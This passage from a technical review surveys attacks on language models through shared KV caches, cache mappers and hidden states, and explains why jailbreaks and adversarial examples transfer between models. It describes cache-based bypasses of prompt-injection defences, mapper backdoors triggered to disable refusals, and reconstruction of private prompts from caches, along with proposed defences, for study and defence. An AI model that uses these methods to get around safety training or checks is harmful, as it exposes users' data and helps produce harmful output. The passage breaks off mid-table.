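The results undermine split inference as a privacy measure. In split inference, a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends only the hidden states to a server, so the text never leaves the device. But the server's operator may have the weights of the whole model, and could then recover the text from the states. Similarity between models would matter to an eavesdropper only if the weights were private or the operator disguised the states, for instance by secretly rotating them. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling the user's text and should have the same legal duties. The evidence supports this for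 a full set of states from a public model, but for a single state it shows only that the information is present.

### Why agents exchange caches

Some systems now send hidden states or caches on purpose. *When Latent Agents Lie* tested a setup in which several agents each held part of the evidence for a question and sent a coordinator either a short written message or a full KV cache. All used the same model, Qwen3-4B. On 7,405 questions that required combining facts, the coordinator gave the exact answer 45% of the time with caches and 24% with text. On a smaller set of 65 problems, the figures were 34% and 23%, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance. The caches in this smaller set averaged about 279 megabytes per problem.

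Passing a cache also saves time, because the receiving model can skip prefill. But a cache normally works only in the model that made it, so agents built on different models need a mapper, which translates one model's keys and values into another's. Developers fit the mapper on texts that both models have processed. The simplest kind is a set of linear maps fitted by ridge regression, which Zero2Text also uses on embeddings.

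In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) cite an NVIDIA mapper that kept 73% to 98% of the receiving model's accuracy and cut prefill time by a factor of 2.7 to 25. They tested four types of mapper with three model families (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Ministral 3). Every mapper lowered accuracy, by 3 to 14 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and by up to 46 points on mathematics problems.

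An operator who builds a mapper has already made the translation that a thief would otherwise have to find, and has made it with paired data that an outsider would struggle to get. Mappers also break the assumption in earlier cache security research that the model reading a cache is the one that produced it. Safety training often relies on the same assumption, because developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions in text that the model processes itself.

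### Reading the prompt from a cache

Caches reveal private inputs even without a mapper. *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct private information from the caches that agents share. When four Qwen3-4B agents passed unprotected caches along a chain, the attack succeeded 87% of the time.

Mapping a cache into another model's space doesn't hide the prompt. Baser and colleagues wrote 500 artificial private records, such as medical intake forms and bank disputes, each with ten fields. They tried to read the records from mapped caches, knowing only the receiving model, which was public. With the default mapper between two Qwen3 models, they recovered 94.6% of tokens and all ten fields of every record.

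An observer can read the sender's prompt without the sender's model, and the first layer of the cache is the weak point. A model computes that layer's keys and values before attention combines information across tokens, so each pair nearly identifies a single token. Mappers for Qwen3 and Ministral 3 exposed 94.5% to 100% of tokens. Those for Llama 3 reproduced the first layer less accurately and exposed 79% to 94%, enough to recover names and diagnoses but not most strings of digits. Leaving out the first layer would not protect the prompt, because probes trained on public text recovered 51% to 86% of tokens from deeper layers of the mapped Qwen3 caches.

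LCGuard is a proposed remedy for leaks between agents that share a model. It alters each cache before the sender shares it. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the private input, which means minimising a reconstruction loss L_rec. The network that alters the cache learns to minimise

L_task − β L_rec

where L_task measures how badly the agents do their job and β sets how much weight privacy gets. The altered cache should therefore be useful to the next agent and useless to the decoder. The table gives results for four agents in a chain, with helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

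| Model | Protection | Attack success | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 87.1% | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-4B | Added noise | 33.2% | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-4B | LCGuard | 21.6% | 0.710 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 88.5% | 0.805 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Added noise | 31.5% | 0.305 |
| Gemma 2 9B | LCGuard | 20.5% | 0.735 |

LCGuard preserves far more of the agents' usefulness than noise does, but about one attack in five still succeeds. Success also depends on the attacker, rising in a separate test from 28.5% with a weak decoder to 36.5% with a stronger one that had only four layers. Asif and colleagues did not test the kind of first-layer attack that Baser and colleagues used, and they leave agents with different models to future work. Their results for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B warrant caution because the attack and helpfulness scores are identical to three decimal places on two different benchmarks.

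### When another model reads the text

A cache can also let a request or a planted instruction bypass the receiving model's safety training. For example, a main agent might ask a cheaper agent to read a web page and get back a cache instead of a summary. The main agent then answers without processing the page itself.

Baser and colleagues tested this with Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. They planted a harmless instruction in the material for 208 tasks and measured how often the model followed it.

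| Model that processed the text | How the cache reached Meta-SecAlign | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign itself | No transfer | 0.4% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B | Directly, with no mapper | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Through four mappers fitted on web text | 26.2–29.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Through the worst of eight mappers | 44.2% |

In the second row, Meta-SecAlign lost most of its protection without any mapper, just because a model without the same training had processed the text. Translation errors are therefore not the main cause. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B followed only slightly more of the instructions (34.7%) when it read the text itself.

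Mapping between models can also weaken refusals without a special attack. Baser and colleagues sent 240 harmful requests through 24 combinations of models and mappers. With an ordinary sending model, the receiving model complied significantly more often in 13 combinations, by up to 25 percentage points. It complied less often with four of the Llama mappers. When the sender was a public copy of the model with its refusal training removed, compliance rose in all 24 combinations, by 16 to 45 points, although the receiving model and the mapper were unchanged.

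HandoffGuard, a proposed defence, corrects the cache on arrival so that the receiving model answers as if it had read the prompt itself. For three pairs of models with a sender of this kind, it cut the receiving models' compliance from 52–60% to 23–27%. On their own, the receiving models complied with 19–30% of the same requests. But an attacker who knew the guard's weights and retrained the sending model against a stricter version of the guard achieved 73–88% compliance.

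### Tampering with caches

An attacker can alter a cache to do damage that doesn't show in the agents' messages. In "When Latent Agents Lie", replacing part of one agent's cache with random values cut the coordinator's accuracy on 65 problems from 32% to zero, while that agent's written message still looked normal. A check for unusually large values caught every such case, but it caught none when an attacker with full access to the model's weights kept the values at a normal size, and accuracy still fell to 8%.

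A keyed checksum works better against changes in transit. The sender computes a short code from the cache and a secret key, and the receiver checks that the code matches the cache. This check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones, although the test mostly used stored descriptions of the caches rather than the full data. A compromised sender can still attach a valid code to a malicious cache.

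Attackers can also target the mapper. Baser and colleagues showed that someone who supplies part of its training data can make it disable refusals whenever a prompt contains a chosen trigger. With one Qwen3 mapper, the attack raised compliance with harmful requests containing the trigger from 21% to between 38% and 49%. Accuracy did not fall, and without the trigger the altered mapper looked safer than the original.

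*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) proposes watermarking the cache itself. The sender adds small positive or negative amounts to secretly chosen entries of the cached keys and values. A verifier with the secret key then scores how strongly this pattern is present and accepts the cache if the score is above 0.01. In 1,500 handoffs between Qwen3-4B agents solving mathematics problems, the lowest score with the right secret key was 0.291 and the highest with a wrong one was 0.007. The watermark did not reduce accuracy. When the secret key also depended on the question, only 1 of 500 caches reused from an earlier question passed, compared with all 500 when it did not.

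KVMARK is good at showing where a cache came from but much weaker at showing that nobody has changed it. Beheshti and Xu report 100% detection under every tampering attack, but they were detecting the watermark in the altered caches, so those caches would have passed under their own rule.

| Change to the cache | Average score | Accuracy of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Compression to 8 bits | 0.296 | 93.0% |
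| Targeted shift of keys and values | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Large random change to keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0% |

A stricter threshold would catch the large random change. But the targeted shift, which ruined the agents' answers, scored higher on average than harmless compression, so no threshold could reliably reject the shift and accept the compression. Scores for individual layers are more sensitive. In one test, they fell at all 17 altered layers and at none of the 19 others. But that test compared each altered cache with its original, which a verifier in a real system would not have. Beheshti and Xu suggest comparing the scores with typical values instead, but did not test this.

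KVMARK can also expose some compromised senders. If an agent replaces the cache it received with an invented one, the earlier agents' watermarks disappear. The verifier wrongly found them in at most 5 of 500 such cases. An agent that keeps the earlier cache and adds malicious content under its own valid watermark would pass verification. The method also requires all agents to share an architecture, and Beheshti and Xu don't yet know how to make a watermark survive a mapper. Operators who pass caches between different models can still use a keyed checksum to detect changes in transit, but not to determine whether the sending model was safe to rely on.

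## Why some attacks transfer between models and others do not

An attacker who can't reach a model's hidden states or caches can still send it text and images. An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. A jailbreak is an adversarial input that makes a chatbot comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. An attack developed on one model, the surrogate, transfers if it works on a different model, the target.

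*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with the first study of transfer, in 2014. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed jailbreaks on open language models that also worked on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. But in 2024, two teams tried to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, with almost no success.

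*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether an attack transfers depends on where it acts. Models trained on similar data for similar tasks behave alike, so the same change to the input can affect them in similar ways. An attack that changes the vectors inside a model depends on that model's coordinates, so it may fail on another model, which generally uses different ones.

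### Two networks with the same behaviour

The argument starts with a network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes its output with a list of weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and the weights Qᵀw. It computes exactly the same function as the first network in different coordinates, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel when the weights are applied to the representation.

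An input-space attack changes x. The networks give the same output for every input, including altered ones, so the attack does the same damage to both. A representation-space attack instead adds a vector δ to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ, and the second's by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

Adding the same vector δ to both networks' representations changes their outputs equally only for special combinations of δ and Q, the matrix that relates their coordinates. Suppose the first network has weights w = (3, 4) and representation φ(x) = (2, 1), which give an output of 10. The second network's coordinates differ by a quarter turn, so its weights are (−4, 3), its representation is (−1, 2), and its output is also 10. Adding δ = (0.6, 0.8) to the first network's representation raises its output to 15, the most that a change of length 1 can achieve. Adding the same δ to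 the second network's representation changes its output by −2.4 + 2.4 = 0.

Gupta and colleagues define the transfer ratio R as the effect on the target divided by the effect on the attacked network. The strongest attack of a given length points along w. If Q is a rotation, with reflection allowed, the ratio for this attack is

R = w · (Qw) / |w|² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. R is 1 if the attack transfers fully, 0 if it has no effect on the target, and negative if it pushes the target's output the wrong way.

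For a random rotation, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, and R behaves like one entry of a random vector of length 1. The squares of all H entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/H. R itself averages 0, and its average size is about

√(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096, this is roughly 0.012, so the attack keeps about 1% of its strength on average, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way. H must quadruple to halve that average. Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially with H, which is true of the chance of strong transfer but not of the average. With H = 4,096, the chance that R is above 0.1 or below −0.1 is less than three in a billion.

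When Q is a rotation, the two networks' representations have the same neighbours and distances, and their CKA is exactly 1, but the attack almost always fails. Even if two networks converged perfectly by the usual measures, an attacker could not reuse changes to hidden states without first mapping them into the target's coordinates.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't compute identical functions and that a random rotation is a crude model of how they differ. The derivation gives a baseline for two models that share no coordinates.

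### Tests on trained networks

Gupta and colleagues first tested the prediction on ten image classifiers that had the same design and training images and differed only in their random starting points. Input-space attacks worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers the attacker had not used. Attacks on hidden layers fooled the attacked networks but rarely any others. Making these attacks stronger or developing them on several classifiers at once did not make them transfer better. Attacks on an early layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

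For language models, the team used soft prompts, which are learned vectors that an attacker places before the vectors for the user's text. Soft prompts can't be typed, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. The team developed soft prompts on eight models and tried them on others with the same vector length, but almost none made those models' answers more harmful. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from image classifiers because the soft prompts' strength varied a lot between attempts, even on the models they were developed on, and because the comparison with text jailbreaks relies on Zou and colleagues' results for other models.

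In one experiment, soft prompts transferred between models with a common ancestor. Researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave 13 related models. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other models as on the one the attacker had used to create them.

| | The 13 related models | Independently developed models |
|---|---|---|
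| Average cosine similarity of hidden states for the same text | Above 0.9 | Below 0.05 |
| CKA | Above 0.99 | About 0.4 to 0.99 |
| Transfer of soft prompts | Consistent | Almost none |

Some pairs of independent models scored nearly as high on centered kernel alignment (CKA) as the related models did. The comparison used only 100 texts, which inflates CKA, and CKA stays the same when a model's representations are rotated. Raw cosine similarity is sensitive to rotation, and it clearly separated the related pairs from the independent ones.

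The related models share coordinates because they inherited them, so their shared weakness is not evidence of convergence. The weakness still matters in practice because developers publish many fine-tuned versions of popular open models, and an attacker who can insert vectors into one could develop the attack on another.

Many vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a language model, and a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues developed text jailbreaks on two such models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They tended to be higher when the target used the same language model as the models the jailbreaks were developed on, and the choice of vision encoder made little difference.

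Earlier work had found almost no transfer of image jailbreaks between models of this kind, even when the attacker developed them on eight models together. Gupta and colleagues argue that this is because an image reaches the language model only as vectors from the projector, so an image attack works like an attack on representations. No two of the models they compared had similar vectors just after the projector. When they altered those vectors directly instead of the image, the attacks did transfer.

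An image is a representation only in a loose sense, since the attacker still changes only the input. The failures to transfer may also be specific to universal jailbreaks, in which one image has to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues note that other teams have transferred narrower image attacks, such as changing a model's answer about a single picture.

### Predicting which language models share weaknesses

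Text jailbreaks transfer much better between some language models than between others. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether similar representations predict transfer among 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion weights.

The similarity score was based on 10,000 harmless prompts, to keep safety training from influencing it. It was a stricter version of neighbour overlap, using 100 neighbours per prompt. Two models that share half their neighbours score 0.33 instead of 0.5. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5.

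Angell and colleagues measured vulnerability by giving every model the same 10,329 adversarial prompts and collecting ten answers to each. A language-model judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and the prompt succeeds if at least one score reaches 0.5.

Angell and colleagues then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target model was stronger on the source model than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. They averaged the values for the two directions of transfer.

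Highly similar models reliably shared weaknesses, since no highly similar pair had a low AUROC. But some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, so a company that picks a backup model with very different representations can't assume that an attack on the first model will fail on the second. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the final version of the study, reports that deliberately making one model more similar to another increased transfer, although this also changed how the model behaved.

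The evidence covers 190 distinct pairs of models. The reported figure of 380 counts each pair once in each direction, which adds no information because both measures are symmetric. Angell and colleagues also chose the layer at which they measured similarity because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship would probably be weaker on new models. They found a tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs. AUROC also doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. It can be high for a target that resists nearly every attack, provided that the few prompts that succeed were strong on the source model.

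*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks tended to transfer more between similar models within a family, but somewhat less between similar models from different families. It compared about a dozen language models from three families, measuring their similarity on harmful prompts and how often attacks developed on one model succeeded on another. The rank correlation between CKA, a similarity measure, and transfer was 0.91 within families and −0.34 across them. Three other similarity measures showed the same reversal, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 within families and −0.30 to −0.69 across them.

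The results across families don't support Wertheizer and colleagues' conclusion that shared geometry makes attacks transfer. Some targets are much weaker than others, which may explain the reversal. Attacks developed on other models succeeded about a third of the time on an undefended Mistral model, but 1% to 6% of the time on four other models. A weak target raises the success rate of every pair it belongs to, however different the two models are. AUROC largely avoids this problem because it compares prompts on the same target, which may be why the two studies disagree.

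Tests of the proposed defence also leave open whether similar representations cause attacks to transfer. The defence trains a model to move its representations of harmful prompts away from another model's, but transfer to Mistral also fell to zero when the training left this part out.

### Attacks developed on public image encoders

Research on CLIP and similar encoders, which learn from images paired with captions, suggests that images are not a safe channel, despite the failed image jailbreaks. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) developed a single faint pattern and added it to every image in eight collections. They then tested nine encoders that they had not used to develop the pattern. The table shows the average share of accuracy that the encoders lost, so a fall from 80% to 40% would count as 50%.

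| Encoders available when developing the pattern | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 16 | 69% |
| 32 | 74% |
| 64 | 76% |

A pattern that works on many encoders presumably depends less on the peculiarities of any one of them, but the gains became small after 16 encoders. With 64, the loss ranged from 57% to 98% depending on the collection. On one standard collection, the same pattern reduced the caption quality of four vision-language models by 29% to 64%, even though those models, unlike CLIP encoders, had learned to generate text.

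Transfer between encoders also depended on direction. Patterns developed on transformer encoders worked on convolutional ones, an older design, but the reverse transfer was poor. CKA and neighbour overlap give the same score whichever model comes first, so they can't explain the difference.

A simple approximation can. Let g_S and g_T be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's errors, which record how fast each error grows as each pixel changes. A small change of length ε that points along g_S raises the target's error by about

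ε |g_T| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine plays the same part as R did for representation-space attacks. The difference is that both gradients refer to the same pixels, so no change of coordinates comes between them, and the cosine can be well above zero if the models react to the same features. The cosine is the same in both directions, but the length |g_T| depends on which model is the target. An attack will do less to a model whose error grows slowly, and Huang and colleagues did find that transformer encoders are generally harder to fool.

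*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to study which part of an attack transfers. The attacks were developed on a surrogate, a transformer version of CLIP, using either photographs or images with almost no content, such as random noise. All of them worked on the surrogate. The attacks developed on near-empty images remained fairly effective on a convolutional version of CLIP, but lost more of their strength on two models that combine images and text differently. Attacks developed on photographs had gradients that matched those two models better. An attack therefore seems to have a part that depends on what the picture shows and is common to many models, and a part that depends on the surrogate and mainly affects related models.

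Attacks developed on public encoders also work on closed commercial models. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs using only CLIP encoders, then asked commercial models to describe each picture in one sentence. A vision-language model judged whether the attack had spoiled the description.

| Target | Success of three earlier methods | Success of the new method |
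|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46–64% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37–59% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53–64% | 82% |

An attacker would only need to show the model the picture. But a wrong description is a more modest result than a jailbreak, so these figures are compatible with the failures that Gupta and colleagues set out to explain. The comparison also doesn't include random noise of the same strength, which would show how often descriptions go wrong without an attack. The weakest method scored 13% on an open model called InternVL3, so ordinary errors probably account for only a small part of the higher scores.

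Zhang and colleagues also checked whether models rely on the same parts of an image. They marked the most important fifth of each image for three encoders, then measured the overlap between two encoders by dividing the area marked for both by the area marked for either. The encoder SigLIP scored 0.16 with one version of CLIP and 0.10 with another, while two random selections would score about 0.11. Zhang and colleagues consider this low overlap one reason that many attacks transfer poorly, but encoders that rely on different regions can still be vulnerable to some of the same attacks.

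### Other explanations for transfer

Similar representations may accompany transfer without causing it. Attacks may instead transfer because the surrogate and the target contain the same component. Zhang and colleagues point out that most earlier studies of encoder attacks assumed the target used the surrogate's encoder or a very similar one. In their own tests on open models, attacks succeeded 55% of the time on LLaVA, which is built around a CLIP encoder, and about 40% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, whose designs differ more from the surrogate's. Shared components would also explain why Gupta and colleagues' text jailbreaks worked better on models with the same underlying language model.

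But shared components can't be the whole explanation, because input-space attacks transferred between Gupta and colleagues' ten image classifiers, which had no trained weights in common. The results for the commercial models are harder to interpret because outsiders don't know what those models' vision encoders have in common with public ones.

Those ten classifiers were trained on the same images, so shared training data may be a second alternative explanation. Wertheizer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Michael Li and others, which found that overlap in training data increases both representational similarity and transfer. If so, similarity could predict transfer only because both have the same cause. Huang and colleagues provide a more indirect sign that training data matters. The patterns they developed on encoders trained with satellite and aerial pictures looked like such pictures.

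It is less clear how much training data contributes to similarity between language models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's type of architecture predicted its CKA with other models better than its developer or the origin of its training data did. The results for neighbour overlap were inconclusive. Developers also tend to train on much the same public web text, so models from different companies may have more similar training data than their origins suggest.

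The task itself may also be enough to make attacks transfer. If only a few features of an image reveal what it shows, every accurate classifier has to use them, and an attack that alters those features will affect all the classifiers even if their hidden layers differ. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) offers some support for this. It found that attacks developed on image models trained on adversarial examples to make them more resistant transferred better than attacks developed on ordinary models. The paper's explanation is that resistant models depend more on robust features, which many models share.

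*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) defines transferable attacks without reference to a particular surrogate or target. An attacker sends inputs to a defender, who may use any model that can be trained with a given amount of computing power. The attacker wins if the inputs cause many errors while looking just like ordinary data, and an attack is transferable if it beats every such defender. Głuch and colleagues use cryptography to construct a classification task for which such an attack exists. They also prove that the defender can always win on tasks of limited complexity, specifically those with bounded VC dimension.

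Whether such an attack is possible therefore depends on the task and on each side's computing power, not on the representations of particular models. In 2017, Florian Tramèr and colleagues conjectured that attacks would transfer between any two models that are accurate but easy to fool, though they also showed that this isn't true in general. The theorem by Głuch and colleagues doesn't establish which kind of task image recognition is, and it doesn't cover text generation. So it shows that attacks can transfer because of the task and each side's computing power, but not whether this is the usual reason.

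The two-network derivation favours behaviour as the explanation for why input-space attacks transfer. If two models behave identically, any such attack that works on one will work on the other, whatever coordinates their hidden states use. Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that two models have similar hidden states. The best evidence that similar hidden states help attacks transfer is the experiment in which Angell and colleagues made models' hidden states more similar. But the models' behaviour changed too, so the experiment can't show which change affected transfer.

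### Whether transfer grows as models converge

Huh and colleagues argue that models' representations have become more alike over time. If this similarity helps attacks transfer, transfer should be increasing with each generation of models. Gupta and colleagues speculate that convergence might eventually allow a single representation-space attack to work on many models, but they leave the effect of model size to future work. No published study appears to have tracked both similarity and transfer across several generations.

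*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested whether attacks transfer between four generations of Google's Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026. Mitra developed a set of attacks on each generation and replayed it on the other three. On the model they were developed for, 12% to 34% of attacks produced a harmful answer, compared with only 1.4% to 7.9% on other generations. Transfer rates were lowest on the newest model, Gemma 4, at 1.4% to 2.8%.

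If convergence were the main influence on transfer, one would expect the opposite. But Gemma 4 was also the hardest of the four to attack directly, so better safety training could have hidden an increase in transfer due to convergence. Mitra did not measure similarity, and repeated each set of attacks only three times. The verdicts are also uncertain, because a larger judge model confirmed 74% of the answers that the first judge had labeled harmful. An earlier version of the study counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made transfer look 6 to 16 times as common.

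Zhang and colleagues' results show no clear trend over time either. Their method succeeded about as often on GPT-5.4 as on the much older GPT-4o, but two models from one company aren't enough to establish a trend, and nobody outside the company can measure how similar either model is to CLIP. Angell and colleagues found a tighter relationship among larger models, but that finding is about model size rather than change over time.

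A convincing test would need models from several developers and several years, a similarity measure corrected for chance, and a way to separate how well attacks transfer from how well each target resists attacks in general. Comparing transferred attacks with attacks developed directly on the same target, as Mitra did, is one way to make that separation.

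## Moving steering vectors and probes between models

A steering vector or a probe is a direction in one model's hidden-state space. It usually doesn't work if copied directly into another model, for the same reason that attacks on hidden states fail to transfer without a map between the two models' spaces. Often it can't be copied at all, because the two models' hidden states have different numbers of dimensions. But a direction may keep its function if someone first fits a map between the spaces.

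*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested copying steering vectors directly between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have the same length. Each question offered two answers, one of which showed a trait such as sycophancy. In 13 of 14 tests, a model given the other's steering vector put a probability of 45% to 56% on the answer showing the trait, so its choice became almost random, whichever answer it had favored before.

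### Two rules for two kinds of direction

As with embeddings, a developer can fit the map to paired data, here the hidden states of models A and B for the same texts. The map consists of a matrix M and a constant b:

h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + b_AB

The texts don't have to mention the concept that the steering vector or probe is about, and they don't need labels.

A steering vector is a change to a hidden state. If A's state changes by δ, the mapped state changes by M_AB δ, because the constant b_AB is the same before and after and cancels. A steering vector therefore goes through the forward map:

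δ_B = M_AB δ_A

A probe w turns a hidden state into a score, w · h_A. Someone who has only B's hidden state must first estimate A's, using a map fitted in the reverse direction, h_A ≈ M_BA h_B + b_BA. Putting this into the score gives

w · h_A ≈ (M_BAᵀ w) · h_B + constant

so the probe for B is the transpose of the reverse map applied to the probe for A:

w_B = M_BAᵀ w_A

A small example shows why the rules differ. Suppose B's hidden states are the same as A's except that the first entry is doubled. Adding the steering vector (1, 1) to the state (3, 4) in A gives (4, 5). The corresponding states in B are (6, 4) and (8, 5), so the steering vector for B is (2, 1). A probe with the same numbers, (1, 1), needs the opposite correction:

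| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state in A | (3, 4) | (4, 2) |
| Score from the probe (1, 1) in A | 7 | 6 |
| Hidden state in B | (6, 4) | (8, 2) |
| Score in B under the probe rule, (0.5, 1) | 7 | 6 |
| Score in B under the steering rule, (2, 1) | 16 | 18 |

The steering rule puts the texts in the wrong order. If the two spaces differed only by a rotation, both rules would give the same vector.

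Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how the choice of rule affects transfer between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Probes moved into Gemma under the probe rule kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. Under the steering rule they kept between −10% and 17% (negative means worse than chance). Steering vectors moved out of Gemma had 62% to 81% of the effect of the target model's own vectors under the steering rule and almost none under the probe rule. Between Llama and Qwen, using the steering rule for probes reduced performance much less, so a developer who tested only that pair might not notice the mistake.

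### The 2025 demonstrations

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that a map of this kind exists between any two models that share training data and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They assume that every hidden state is a weighted sum of features from one universal set, and that each model stores those features in its own smaller space. If a text activates the same features equally strongly in both models, multiplying one model's hidden state by a matrix and adding a constant vector gives the other's.

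Bello and colleagues fitted a map from the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to the 9-billion one, using ten million tokens of general text. Steering vectors transferred from the small model made the large one write in capitals, mention dogs or switch to French. On multiple-choice tasks, the large model's preferences under transferred vectors correlated highly with its preferences under its own vectors. However, they added the map's constant term to each transferred vector, although it should cancel out. All the transferred vectors therefore shared a component unrelated to their concepts, which makes the correlations harder to interpret.

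Some maps between related models can be fitted without any text. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps to the vectors that models use to score each possible next token. They used the maps to transfer steering vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to the 8-billion-parameter version.

Huang and colleagues moved vectors for eleven concepts between model families, using Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results for Llama 2 with vectors from Qwen2. GPT-4o mini rated how happy or fearful the answers were, from 0 to 10. Corrigibility is a model's willingness to accept correction. It was measured as the probability that the model chose the answer showing that willingness.

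| Concept | No steering | Llama 2's own vector | Transferred, map fitted on texts about the concept | Transferred, map fitted on texts about another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 5.6 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Fear | 5.7 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| Corrigibility | 64% | 91% | 91% | 74% |

The fitting method alone could produce the apparently perfect transfer in the fourth column. For corrigibility, the steering vector is the average difference between hidden states for paired texts, and Huang and colleagues fitted the map on those same texts. If there are fewer texts than entries in each hidden state, a least-squares map can generally reproduce the target's hidden state for every text exactly. It then maps the source's steering vector exactly to the one computed from the target's hidden states for those texts, even if the two models have nothing in common.

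The last column is a better test because the map was fitted without the concept's texts. Transfer still usually worked, but its effect was much weaker. Across all the models, concepts and measures in the published tables, transferred vectors did better than no steering in 96 of 108 comparisons with the first kind of map and 86 of 108 with the second, often by small margins.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, used learned maps to transfer safety interventions in experiments on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. One intervention removed backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, and another changed how models respond to harmful prompts. They report that steering vectors changed the target model's outputs predictably, and that smaller models could help align larger ones. According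 to Bello and colleagues, most of the maps in this study were nonlinear and trained on the same data as the steering vectors, and the simpler maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant, gave mixed or negative results.

### Comparing what hidden states do to the output

The best evidence for a simple map comes from a comparison of how hidden states affect a model's output. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used the Jacobian lens, a method that Wes Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. It finds a direction for each word at a chosen layer of a model:

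1. The model scores each possible next word by multiplying its final hidden state, entry by entry, with a fixed vector u for that word and adding the results.
2. A small change to one entry of an earlier hidden state changes the entries of the final one. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, with a column for each entry of the earlier state and a row for each entry of the final one.
3. The effects vary with the text, so the method averages the tables over many texts and positions to get one matrix, J.
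4. The word's direction is v = Jᵀu. Of all small changes of a given size at the earlier layer, a change along v raises the word's score the most on average.

Suppose hidden states have two entries, J has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the word "dog" has u = (1, 1). Then v = (3, 1). Adding (0.1, 0) to the earlier hidden state changes the final hidden state by (0.2, 0.1) and raises the score for "dog" by 0.3, which equals the dot product of v and (0.1, 0).

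The directions for all words make up the model's Jacobian space, or J-space. Murphy and Brostow first compared 23 language models from five families by the angles between their directions for 1,456 words. In late layers, the average CKA between models from different families was 0.78 after correction for chance by a formula. It was 0.64 for the fixed vectors u alone, so the layers in between contributed to the agreement. Similarity grew with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

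They then transferred directions between 17 of the models, which had about 1 to 13 billion parameters. They tested 56 pairs, each with a source and a target model from different families. For each pair, they fitted a Procrustes map on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. In late layers, adding a transferred direction made the intended word the target model's top prediction at least 97% of the time in every size group.

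A harder test is whether a transferred direction has the same side effects as the target model's own direction. For example, steering a model toward "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow measured how each direction changed about 2,500 other words and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of changes.

| Map | Middle of the model | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
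| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
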